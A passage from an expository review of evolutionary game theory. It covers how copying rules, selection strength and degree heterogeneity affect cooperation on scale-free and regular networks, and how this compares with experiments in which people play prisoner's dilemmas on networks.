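Maciejewski and colleagues instead varied how many games took place between updates. Each player's payoffs accumulated until it copied a neighbour, then reset to zero. Scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices when there were few games between updates. This difference almost disappeared when there were many, because players on a lattice also became unequal. Those who had gone longer without copying anyone had played more games and built up larger totals.

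## How the copying rule and the strength of selection change the result

Hubs earn more than other nodes when each player's payoffs are added up. Whether this helps cooperators also depends on how players choose whom to copy and how strongly earnings influence that choice. Under some rules, random graphs sustain more cooperation than scale-free networks. When selection is weak, researchers can calculate the outcome instead of simulating it, and in most of these calculations cooperation does better on networks where every player has the same number of neighbours.

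### Three rules with average payoffs

Wu, Xu and Wang, in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, tested three rules soon after Santos and Pacheco's 2005 paper. They ran the weak game on Barabási-Albert networks with 10,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4, and half the players cooperated at first. Players compared average payoffs under all three rules:

- Under copy-the-best, cooperators survived at every T from 1 to 2, but their share fell quickly and was low over most of the range.
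- Under proportional imitation, they also survived throughout, though hardly any were left above T = 1.4.
- Under the Fermi rule, with the noise K between 0.02 and 0.04, they died out above a certain T. This limit was higher when there was less noise.

Random regular graphs of degree 4 gave broadly similar results under each rule, and Wu and colleagues saw no clear advantage for scale-free networks. Averaging the payoffs probably explains this better than the rules do. When they went back to total payoffs under proportional imitation, cooperators were again in the majority at every value of T.

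The copying rule affected whether cooperators could die out completely. Under copy-the-best and proportional imitation, players never copy a neighbour who earned less, so a few well-placed groups of cooperators can last indefinitely. Under the Fermi rule, any cooperator may occasionally copy a less successful defector, so even a well-placed group can gradually disappear.

### Copy-the-best with total payoffs

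Roca and colleagues replaced proportional imitation with copy-the-best, keeping total payoffs and the same three networks of mean degree 8. Averaged over all prisoner's dilemmas with S between −1 and 0, cooperation under copy-the-best was highest on Erdős-Rényi graphs and lower on both random regular graphs and Barabási-Albert networks. In the stag hunt, cooperation under this rule fell as degrees became more unequal. Hubs increased cooperation under both rules only in the snowdrift game.

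Durán and Mulet's results fit the first half of this pattern, since they also found more cooperation on Erdős-Rényi graphs than on equal-degree graphs under copy-the-best. Very large hubs may harm cooperation under this rule because they change strategy too quickly. In the earlier example, two linked hubs at T = 1.8 each have 20 other neighbours, half of them cooperating. The cooperating hub earns 10 at first and the defecting hub earns 19.8. Under proportional imitation, the cooperating hub usually kept its strategy until the defecting hub's neighbours had turned to defection and lowered that hub's payoff.

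Under copy-the-best, the cooperating hub switches to defection immediately. In the same generation, its 20 neighbours all copy its earlier cooperation, which had earned it 10. The hub then earns 36 by defecting against them, they copy it, and after two generations everyone defects.

A cooperating hub can avoid this if it starts with a higher payoff than the defecting hub. When half of each hub's neighbours cooperate, the cooperating hub needs more than T/(1 + S) times as many neighbours as the defecting hub. At T = 1.5, this threshold is 1.5 times as many when S = 0 and three times as many when S = −0.5.

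The timing of updates matters less than the copying rule. Huberman and Glance had questioned Nowak and May's lattice results because cooperation in one game disappeared when players updated one at a time. Roca and colleagues compared simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating on the eight-neighbour lattice. The results were almost identical under proportional imitation. Under copy-the-best, they differed noticeably only in a small region that includes Huberman and Glance's game and consists mostly of snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3.

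### Rules that look beyond one neighbour's earnings

Under the best-response rule, the network has almost no effect. Roca and colleagues gave each player a 10 per cent chance per generation of switching to the best reply to its neighbours' current strategies. The results on random graphs, lattices and scale-free networks with mean degrees of 4 and 8 were close to those of a well-mixed population, except in the stag hunt on lattices.

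If players choose the best reply to their neighbours instead of copying them, they always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always the best reply. Hubs lose their importance in the snowdrift game too. If a fraction x of a player's neighbours cooperate, cooperating earns x + S(1 − x) per neighbour and defecting earns Tx, so cooperating is better when x is below S/(S + T − 1). The number of neighbours multiplies both payoffs, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Players also ignore what a hub has earned, so they don't copy successful hubs.

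Conformity can also cancel the advantage that hubs give cooperators. In *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (2009), players chose strategies based partly on earnings and partly on which strategy was common around them. On networks with a mean degree of 8, a propensity to conform of 0.2 or more removed any important difference between scale-free networks and rings in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

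Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, found a copying rule that reverses the ranking of networks. Each player compares the average earnings of cooperators and defectors among itself and all its neighbours, then adopts the more successful strategy. Earnings accumulate over several rounds before resetting to zero.

One set of simulations used the weak prisoner's dilemma on networks of 1,024 nodes with a mean degree of 6. With a temptation payoff of T = 1.9 and earnings accumulating over 30 rounds, there was almost no cooperation on Barabási-Albert (scale-free) networks or regular graphs, while small-world networks and random graphs sustained a fairly high level. Cooperators were no more common at the hubs than elsewhere. On the scale-free networks, populations tended towards either full cooperation or full defection, and at this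 T most ended in defection.

Accumulating earnings did not cause the reversal, because scale-free networks still had the most cooperation when players accumulated earnings in the same way but used Santos and Pacheco's rule. The reversal occurred only for T between roughly 1.6 and 2. At T = 1.5, scale-free networks did well under the new rule too.

### When earnings matter less

Lowering β in the Fermi rule gradually weakens selection. Roca and colleagues lowered it from 10 to 0.01 on Barabási-Albert networks with a mean degree of 8 and on the eight-neighbour lattice. At β = 10, the results resembled those under proportional imitation. As β fell, both networks had less and less effect on cooperation.

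The table shows what these values mean for a player considering either an ordinary neighbour that earned 2 more than the player or a hub that earned 96 more.

| β | Chance of copying the ordinary neighbour | Chance of copying the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | nearly 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | nearly 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.72 |

With total payoffs, selection can therefore be weak among ordinary nodes and still quite strong around large hubs. This may be why Pinheiro and colleagues still saw runs reach full cooperation on scale-free networks at β = 0.1. The mathematical results apply when selection is weak everywhere, which requires that even the largest hubs' payoffs hardly affect who copies whom.

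### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) studied the donation game on networks where everyone has k neighbours. They mainly used death-birth updating, where a dead individual's neighbours compete for its place with chances proportional to their fitness. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is close to zero. At w = 0.01, a neighbour that earned 10 has a fitness of 1.09 and one that earned nothing has 0.99. If they are the only two candidates, the one that earned 10 wins with probability 0.52.

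The theory also measures success differently from the simulations. It uses the fixation probability, which is the chance that the strategy of a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, takes over the whole population. If payoffs had no effect, this probability would be 1/N in a population of N. Selection favours cooperation when the probability is higher than 1/N.

For death-birth updating on a large regular graph, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that this happens when

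b/c > k.

With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost for selection to favour cooperation. This rule comes from a pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a strategy but leaves out larger patterns. Because selection is weak, random copying has time to make neighbours similar before payoffs change the overall number of cooperators.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. In this approximation, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among them than the defector does. At k = 4, each of the cooperator's three other neighbours is 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate than each of the defector's. The additional cooperating neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while helping all k neighbours subtracts kc. The cooperator therefore has the higher expected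 payoff when b is greater than kc.

Small changes to the rule alter this threshold considerably:

| Updating rule | When selection favours cooperation on a large regular graph |
|---|---|
| Death-birth: neighbours compete for an empty place | b/c > k |
| Imitation: the individual also competes to keep its own place | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death: a successful individual replaces a random neighbour | Never |
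| Fermi rule | Never |

Under birth-death updating, a cooperator competes directly with its neighbours, whom it helps, whereas under death-birth updating it competes with the other neighbours of the empty place, most of whom it doesn't help. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, showed that birth-death updating never favours cooperation on regular graphs, even if the population starts with many cooperators in a helpful arrangement.

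The result for the Fermi rule follows from a calculation by Ohtsuki and Nowak, which Roca and colleagues apply to their own payoffs. Under weak selection, a random regular graph has the same effect as changing the payoffs in a well-mixed population. For the Fermi rule, the change adds (S − T + 1)/(k − 2) to S and subtracts it from T. This quantity is negative in every prisoner's dilemma, so the network makes the game harsher by lowering S and raising T. At k = 4, for example, a donation game with b/c = 5 has T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, and the network changes these to T = 1.5 and S = −0.5.

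The threshold also rises in small or dense populations. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki, 2025) gives the more exact condition b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). For N = 100 individuals, the threshold is 4.3 at degree k = 4, 12.3 at k = 10 and 196 at k = 40. At degree 50 and above, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

Zeng and colleagues also let individuals keep their own strategy and play a game against themselves. If this self-link counts as much as a link to a neighbour, their formula for a large network of degree 4 gives a threshold of 3. Under the imitation rule, where individuals can keep their strategy but don't play themselves, the threshold is 6. The lower threshold therefore comes from the game against oneself, which also helped cooperators in Nowak and May's lattice simulations.

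### Unequal degrees raise the threshold

Konno (2010) argued in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks* that, when individuals have different numbers of neighbours, b/c must exceed the mean degree of a neighbour for selection to favour cooperation. Researchers had widely assumed that the threshold was the mean degree of the whole network. The individuals competing for an empty place are all neighbours of it, and neighbours have more links, on average, than nodes in general. If links are random, a neighbour's mean degree is the average squared degree divided by the average degree.

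In a network of 100 nodes where 90 have two neighbours and 10 have 22, the mean degree is (180 + 220)/100 = 4. The average squared degree is (90 × 4 + 10 × 484)/100 = 52, so the mean degree of a neighbour is 52/4 = 13. By Konno's condition, cooperation needs a benefit more than 13 times its cost. On a large regular graph with the same mean degree, the benefit only has to be more than 4 times the cost.

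The hubs cause most of the difference. They are a tenth of the nodes but have 220 of the 400 link ends, so they make up 55 per cent of the candidates to fill a typical empty place. A cooperating hub loses 22c per round, but its advantage over a competing defector is still about one additional cooperating neighbour, worth b.

Unequal degrees hinder cooperation in this setting. The threshold is 5 for an Erdős-Rényi graph with mean degree 4, and about 15 for Devlin and Treloar's randomly rewired Barabási-Albert network with the same mean degree. The mean degree of a neighbour grows with the size of such a network, so small scale-free networks hinder cooperation less, and Konno concludes that selection can never favour cooperation on an infinitely large one.

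Konno's derivation is approximate because it replaces every neighbour with an average one. Its predictions agreed well with simulations on networks of 600 to 700 nodes, but the "scale-free" networks among them had a power-law exponent of 7.5, which leaves practically no large hubs. The simulations therefore support the condition when degrees are mildly unequal, but hardly test it for networks like Barabási and Albert's, where the exponent is 3.

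The condition also depends on total payoffs. If players average their payoffs, a cooperating hub pays c per round like everyone else. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, derived an approximate threshold for this case. When all links are equally strong, it comes to

(N − 2η)/(N/K − 2η),

where K here stands for the mean degree and η is the average squared degree divided by the square of the mean degree. On a regular graph, η is 1 and the formula agrees with the exact one. In the example with ten hubs, η is 52/16 = 3.25 and the threshold is about 5.1, compared with 4.3 for a regular graph of 100 nodes. In a much larger network with the same proportions, both thresholds approach 4. Hubs therefore raise the threshold a great deal when players add up payoffs, but only slightly when they average them.

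### An exact condition for any network

In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) found an exact condition for selection to favour cooperation on any connected network, assuming weak selection and death-birth updating. They used average payoffs and derived the condition by tracing individuals' strategies backwards in time.

Each individual got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Traced back in time, this line of ancestors moves across the network like a random walk. Two individuals whose lines meet have a common ancestor and therefore the same strategy, as there is no mutation. The longer the two lines take to meet, the longer the two individuals are likely to have different strategies.

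Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for two walks that start one, two and three random steps apart. The first starting point is a random node, chosen with probability proportional to its degree. If t₃ is greater than t₁, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

A cooperator receives help from neighbours one step away. It competes with individuals two steps away to fill the empty place that both border, and those competitors receive help from individuals three steps away. When t₃ − t₁ is large, a cooperator has more cooperators around it than its competitors do, which raises its benefit. A cooperator always bears the cost of helping, while its competitors bear it only when they cooperate too. How long they go without cooperating depends on t₂.

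*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the three times for a regular graph as N − 1, N − 2 and N + N/k − 3. With 100 nodes of degree 4, they are 99, 98 and 122. The threshold is 98/(122 − 99), or 4.3 again, and it approaches k as N grows.

On a star, selection can never favour cooperation. Every step leads from the hub to an outer node or back, so walks of one and three steps end in equivalent places, and t₃ equals t₁. Joining two large stars with a single link can change this. The threshold is 5/2 if the link joins their hubs and 3 if it joins two outer nodes. For m large stars whose hubs are all linked, the threshold is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which is 2 for three stars and approaches 3/2 as m grows.

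This works partly because an outer node can copy only its hub, so each star tends to adopt a single strategy. Suppose one star cooperates and the other defects. When the defecting hub dies, the candidates to replace it are defecting outer nodes, which earn nothing, and the cooperating hub, which earns almost b − c on average. When the cooperating hub dies, nearly all the candidates are cooperating outer nodes earning b − c. Cooperation is therefore more likely than defection to spread from star to star, even though defectors have the advantage while a star is mixed.

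Linked stars have extremely unequal degrees and a mean degree of about 2, and their threshold of 3/2 is lower than that of a large ring, where everyone has two neighbours. Unequal degrees don't always hinder cooperation, even under weak selection, because the arrangement of links matters too.

Such arrangements seem to be rare in networks that grow or form at random. Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million networks of 100 to 150 nodes, generated by ten models. Selection could favour cooperation on 71 per cent of them, where the threshold was always above the mean degree. On the rest, it could favour only spite, which means lowering one's own payoff to harm others. The mean degree of a neighbour predicted the threshold reasonably well for many networks, but networks with the same value could have considerably different thresholds. Allen and colleagues also found six-node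 networks with identical degrees but different thresholds.

A lower threshold doesn't always make a network better for cooperators. The threshold is the point at which selection begins to help them, and it doesn't measure how much selection helps beyond that point. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) therefore warns that the threshold alone isn't enough to compare two population structures.

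### Why the theory and the 2005 simulations can both be right

Konno's condition favours regular graphs over scale-free networks, while Santos and Pacheco found far more cooperation on scale-free networks. They were studying different models:

| | Santos and Pacheco's simulations | Weak-selection theory |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Weak prisoner's dilemma, with S = 0 | Donation game, with S below 0 |
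| Payoffs | Totals | Totals or averages, depending on the model |
| Updating rule | Proportional imitation | Death-birth |
| Effect of earnings on copying | Strong | Almost none |
| Initial cooperators | Half the population | One |
| Measure of success | Long-run share of cooperators | Whether one cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N |

The copying rule and the strength of selection affect how long a hub keeps its strategy. In the 2005 simulations, a successful cooperating hub never copies a poorer neighbour, so it can keep cooperating for many generations while its neighbours gradually copy it. Under death-birth updating, every node is equally likely to die, so a hub is replaced once per generation on average. If selection is weak, its replacement takes the strategy of a neighbour chosen almost at random. A cooperating hub surrounded mostly by defectors will therefore probably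 become a defector before it can convert them.

A cooperating hub loses nothing to its defecting neighbours when S is 0, but in the donation game it bears a cost c for every neighbour, which raises Konno's threshold. Strong selection can still make up for this cost. Izquierdo and colleagues saw nearly all players cooperate in a donation game on preferential-attachment networks when the benefit was only 6.3 times the cost, far below the threshold of about 15 for similar networks under weak selection.

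The measures of success can also lead to different conclusions about the same population. In a population of 100, a single cooperator's chance of taking over might rise from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Selection then favours cooperation, although defectors still take over in 98.9 per cent of cases. In contrast, the cooperation that Izquierdo and colleagues observed depended on starting with many cooperators, so a single cooperator would probably have died out.

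The two results are compatible, but the theory does rule out the claim that unequal degrees help cooperators in every prisoner's dilemma. The evidence that they help comes mainly from models with strong selection, total payoffs and S close to 0.

### Stronger links between poorly connected nodes

Recent work on weak selection has found ways for networks with hubs to support more cooperation than regular ones. One is to vary the strength of links. Earlier, Allen and colleagues showed that strong ties between pairs help cooperation. If everyone has three ordinary links and one link that counts w times as much, both for playing and for copying, the threshold in a large population is (w + 3)²/(w² + 3). It is 4 when all links are equal, 3 when w is 3, and 1.6 when w is 10. When w is large, a cooperator's help goes mostly to one partner, who is likely to share its strategy.

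Wang and colleagues make the strength of each link inversely proportional to the product of the degrees at its two ends. If a node has two neighbours, one with two neighbours of its own and the other a hub with 22, the first link has strength 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4 and the second 1/(2 × 22) = 1/44. The node therefore plays with and copies the ordinary neighbour 11 times as much as the hub.

In simulations with 100 nodes and an average of about four neighbours per node, networks with more unequal degrees had higher thresholds when all links were equally strong. With the new strengths, the order reversed, and networks with hubs did better than random regular graphs. The new strengths make no difference on a regular graph because they are the same for every link.

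Wang and colleagues also studied a well-known network of friendships among 34 members of a karate club, where the threshold fell from 7.35 to 3.68. Regular graphs of 34 nodes have thresholds of 4.9 at degree 4 and 6.7 at degree 5, so the club went from being less favourable to cooperation than either graph to more favourable than both. The threshold fell on all 13 real networks they examined. Among nearly 30,000 artificial networks, the share on which selection could favour cooperation at all rose from 79 to 87 per cent.

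This advantage arises because poorly connected nodes mostly ignore the hubs and cooperate in pairs. In Santos and Pacheco's simulations, by contrast, hubs spread cooperation because they had high payoffs and many neighbours copied them.

### Hubs that change their minds less easily

Having hubs update less often than other nodes can also help cooperators. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* gives an approximate threshold for cooperation in large networks with unequal degrees. The threshold is close to the mean degree when everyone updates equally often, and lower when better-connected individuals update less often. Slower updating gives a hub's neighbours more time to copy it before it changes, much as proportional imitation does in the simulations with strong selection.

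Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, varies how individuals choose a strategy instead of how often they do so. Each individual i gives a weight θᵢ to its own strategy and earnings, and compares them with those of sᵢ randomly chosen neighbours. With θᵢ = 0 and all neighbours included, this is ordinary death-birth updating. With θᵢ = 0 and a single neighbour, the individual copies that neighbour regardless of payoffs.

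On scale-free networks, the threshold for cooperation was lower when hubs consulted more neighbours than other nodes did. On regular graphs, cooperation did best when all individuals consulted the same number of neighbours. When an individual consults several neighbours, those neighbours compete with each other, and this kind of competition helps cooperators under death-birth updating.

Giving hubs a larger θ also helped cooperation, although a small increase could harm it. In one experiment, Wang kept θ fixed at a high value for poorly connected nodes and raised it for hubs. The threshold for cooperation first rose and then fell. When θ for hubs was large enough, the threshold was lower than when hubs ignored their own information completely.

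Wang looked for the same pattern on GitHub, a website where programmers work on shared software. The data covered 464,853 developers, with links based on a week of collaboration. Wang defined the best-connected 5 per cent as hubs and counted work on other people's projects as cooperation. A hub was firm if it behaved consistently across projects and often rejected outsiders' contributions to its own projects. It was informed if it had looked at a collaborator's work on the day of the study, for instance by reviewing code.

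| Hub | Average cooperation among its collaborators |
|---|---|
| Uninformed, not firm | 0.327 |
| Uninformed, firm | 0.375 |
| Informed, not firm | 0.444 |
| Informed, firm | 0.544 |

After accounting for hubs' activity and number of collaborators, only firmness remained a reliable predictor. The data fit the model but don't show that firm hubs made their collaborators more cooperative. A popular project may attract both helpful contributors and so many proposals that its owner has to reject most of them. The study also measured cooperation on a single day, so it could not test whether developers copied successful collaborators, as the model assumes.

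## Experiments with people on networks

Researchers have also tested the network predictions on people, who play for money on computers against neighbours they can't identify. In most of these experiments, cooperation declined over the first rounds and the network had little effect on the level it reached. The players seem to have copied successful neighbours much less than simulated players do. The main exception is a pair of experiments on rings, where cooperation remained stable when its benefit was large enough.

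### Two networks of about 600 students

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish high schools. Of these, 625 played on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network with a power-law degree distribution, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, a student chose one action to play with all neighbours. Mutual cooperation earned each player 7 units, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and the other payoffs were 0. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 10/7, or about 1.43.

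The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 with neighbours that changed every round. With fixed neighbours, cooperation dropped quickly from about 60 per cent to 40 per cent, then slowly to about 30 per cent, almost identically on the two networks. With changing neighbours, cooperation was low from the start. Students with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than others, though there were too few such students to measure this precisely.

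In Santos and Pacheco's simulations, by contrast, cooperators were a clear majority on Barabási-Albert networks at this T. But the students saw each neighbour's payoff divided by that neighbour's degree, to keep them from guessing how many neighbours others had. In simulations where players compare such averages, hubs lose most of their benefit, so even students who copied the highest earner on their screen might not have reproduced the 2005 result. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people decide than about what happens when they can see that hubs earn more.

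### Small worlds and clustering

Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, had groups of 18 people play on a ring, a partly rewired ring (the small world) and a random network, all with a mean degree of 4. In a coordination game, players chose the option that was best for everyone more often on the small world than on the other two networks.

The result for the prisoner's dilemma, which lasted 80 rounds, is less clear. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) first describe Cassar's small worlds as more cooperative than random networks, but their detailed discussion of the figures describes small worlds as the least cooperative of the three networks. They doubt that the network caused the difference, because the difference was already about as large in the first 20 rounds as later,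 but 20 rounds may be long enough for a network to have an effect. Their stronger objection is that the estimated effects of clustering and path length were no longer statistically significant once Cassar's analysis accounted for differences between sessions.

Suri and Watts ran experiments online with 24 people who had five neighbours each. Their five networks ranged from a random regular graph, with a clustering coefficient of 0.09, to four separate groups of six, with a coefficient of 1. Players took part in a ten-round public goods game, deciding how much of an endowment to contribute and sharing the enlarged contributions with their neighbours. In 23 games, contributions fell in much the same way on all five networks.

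In further games, a computer controlled four of the 24 positions. People contributed more when these four always gave everything, and less when they gave nothing. Triangles made neighbours' contributions more alike in both cases, so they reinforced low contributions as well as high ones. The generous computer players did not visibly raise contributions beyond their direct neighbours, and people two links away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in games without computer players.

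### What people did instead of copying the best

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues designed an experiment to resemble Nowak and May's simulations. They placed 169 university students on a 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each and used payoffs of 7, 10 and 0 cents, so T was again 1.43. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with changing neighbours and 58 with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation began above 50 per cent, settled at a low level after about 25 rounds, and stayed at around 20 per cent with changing neighbours. It rose to 32 per cent at the start of the final part but soon declined again.

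When Grujić and colleagues simulated copy-the-best on the same lattice, cooperation ended at either zero or close to 100 per cent, never near the level in the experiment. More than 70 per cent of the students' choices matched those of the most successful player nearby, but randomly rearranging the students' positions in the data, while keeping each student's sequence of choices, produced about as many matches. With only two possible choices, many matches occur by chance.

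In the final part, 69 of the 169 students defected most or all of the time, and nine cooperated most or all of the time. Grujić and colleagues call the other 91 "moody conditional cooperators". After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found similar behaviour on both of their networks. The differences in payoff per neighbour that their students saw did not predict the students' next choice.

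Payoffs seem to have had some influence in an experiment by Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They divided 400 biology students into groups of 16 on four-by-four lattices, for 25 rounds. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 per neighbour and mutual defection €0.10, while a defector earned €0.40 from a cooperator, who got nothing. This is a donation game with b/c = 3 and €0.10 added to every payoff. Cooperation started at about 70 per cent and declined, with no significant difference between the 15 groups with fixed neighbours and the ten with changing ones.

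The students were more likely to switch to the other strategy when a neighbour using it had earned more, but they also switched when no neighbour was using it. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected in the next round 28 per cent of the time, though there were only 45 such cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. If cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defect 28 per cent of the time, five of them would all cooperate again with probability 0.72⁵, or 19 per cent, so clusters can hardly last. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, also interpret the results as evidence that switching without an example to copy prevents neighbourhoods from supporting cooperation, at least over the time an experiment can cover.

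Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and found slightly more copying of the best earner than chance would produce. But when they simulated three rules fitted to the students' behaviour, fixed neighbours gave no benefit, even in much larger populations.

The reanalysis also gives mixed support to the idea that moody behaviour comes from people cooperating to reward particular neighbours. If it does, the pattern should disappear when neighbours change every round. This happened on the 13 by 13 lattice, where students with changing neighbours who had just cooperated became less likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. But in the groups of 16, the pattern was much the same with fixed and changing neighbours.

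### Why conditional cooperation makes the network matter less

Suppose everyone cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.3f, where f is the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. If everyone starts by cooperating with probability 0.6, the expected value of f is 0.6 whether a player has two neighbours or 16. In the next round, everyone cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38. The probability then falls to 0.31 and settles at 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, on any network. Hubs have no special influence because nobody considers past earnings, as under the best-response rule.

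This example leaves out the effect of a player's own last move. With that effect included, it matters somewhat whether cooperators are neighbours. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. In the model, cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population, and the experiment with 1,229 students later supported this prediction.

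Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, reached a similar conclusion with an approximate formula based on behaviour measured in experiments. If people respond to the share of their neighbours who cooperate, the formula gives about 35 per cent cooperation on any network. If they respond to the number of neighbours who cooperate, it gives 33 per cent at a mean degree of 4 and 35 per cent at 8. Unequal degrees make no difference in either case.

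*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) offers another possible explanation of the students' behaviour besides conditional cooperation. It fits the data from the same large experiment with a model in which people weigh their own gain against conforming to a norm.

### Stable cooperation when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued that most earlier experiments had used payoffs under which theory predicts no benefit from a network. They tested the condition b/c > k, which Ohtsuki and colleagues had derived for weak selection and death-birth updating.

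Their first experiment had 109 participants in groups of about eight, on rings with one neighbour on each side. The benefit was six times the cost, and each game lasted 50 rounds. With fixed positions, cooperation stayed high and did not decline significantly. When positions changed every round, cooperation fell, and in the second half of the game it was significantly lower than with fixed positions.

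In the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online to play 15 rounds in groups of about 24. Each person had 2, 4 or 6 neighbours (k). Cooperating cost 10 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 units, so the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) was 2, 4 or 6. They tested all nine combinations. When b/c was greater than k, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game and cooperators formed clusters. When b/c was equal to or less than k, cooperation kept falling and no clusters formed. Changing everyone's position each round made cooperation decline even when b/c was greater than k.

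People also experimented less when the condition held. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when it held and 14.1 per cent when it did not. At the lower rate, five such cooperators would all cooperate for another round with probability 0.77. The behaviour of Traulsen and colleagues' students implies a probability of 0.19.

To compare these results with experiments on the weak prisoner's dilemma, Rand and colleagues used a more general version of the condition. For the weak game, this version replaces b/c with (T + 1)/(T − 1), which is 5.67 when T = 10/7. The table lists the earlier experiments, none of which found a clear benefit from the network.

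| Network | Players per network | Rounds with fixed neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Mean degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-by-four lattice | 16 | 25 | 3 | 4 |
| Cassar's three networks | 18 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Suri and Watts's five networks | 24 | 10 | 2.67 | 5 |
| 13 by 13 lattice | 169 | 47 and 58 | 5.67 | 8 |
| 25 by 25 lattice | 625 | 51 | 5.67 | 4 |
| Network with unequal degrees | 604 | 51 | 5.67 | 3.13 |

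Only the two networks of about 600 students satisfied the condition, but cooperation declined on both. The one with unequal degrees would probably satisfy Konno's stricter version too, since its degree distribution implies that a neighbour has about 4.6 neighbours on average if links are random.

Rand and colleagues reply that each of these networks was used only once, and that high-school students may experiment more than older participants. Both points are reasonable, but two very similar cases still conflict. Cooperation fell on the students' lattice, where the ratio was 5.67 and everyone had four neighbours, but levelled off on the online rings with a ratio of 6 and four neighbours. The rings had triangles, which the lattice lacked, and these may have helped sustain cooperation. The online games were also much shorter, so cooperation that levelled off over the last seven of 15 rounds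 could still have declined slowly over 51, as it did among the students.

The condition's success also doesn't show that people copy high earners. A cooperator pays kc and receives b from each cooperating neighbour, so when b/c is greater than k, one cooperating neighbour covers the cost. Rand and colleagues point out that people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it could therefore produce the same result.

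### Memory, time and inherited strategies

People who play the same neighbours for many rounds have a reason to cooperate that the simulated players lack, because their neighbours may stop cooperating if they defect. Repetition alone cannot explain Rand and colleagues' results, since cooperation declined even with fixed neighbours when b/c was too low. But the threat of retaliation is stronger when cooperation is worth more and each person has fewer neighbours, and these conditions also make b/c > k easier to satisfy. Changing positions every round removes both clusters and the chance to retaliate, so comparing it with fixed positions doesn't separate the effects of clustering and retaliation.

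The experiments were also very short compared with the simulations. Most had about 48 rounds or fewer, and Roca and colleagues considered Hauert's 48 generations too few. An experiment could therefore end before cooperation recovered from its initial fall. But more rounds would help only if people eventually copied successful cooperators, and there was no sign of this in the large Spanish experiment.

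*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* notes that imitation is less plausible when players have different partners, because a strategy that works for one may not work for another. For example, a person surrounded by defectors has little to learn from a neighbour who does well among cooperators.

Networks can still affect human cooperation if people choose their own neighbours. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their links often, because they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. Cooperation did not stay high when links changed rarely.

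These experiments are weak evidence about organisms that inherit their strategies. Among bacteria, a successful strategy can spread without any cell observing its neighbours' payoffs, as long as successful cells leave more offspring nearby. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to humans and mention microbiology as a field where networks may still matter. Inherited strategies may also change at random far less often than the students' choices did. In Mittal and colleagues' simulations of the Fermi rule on networks with unequal degrees, cooperation could become more common than defection when random changes were rare, but not when they made up 90 per cent of updates.
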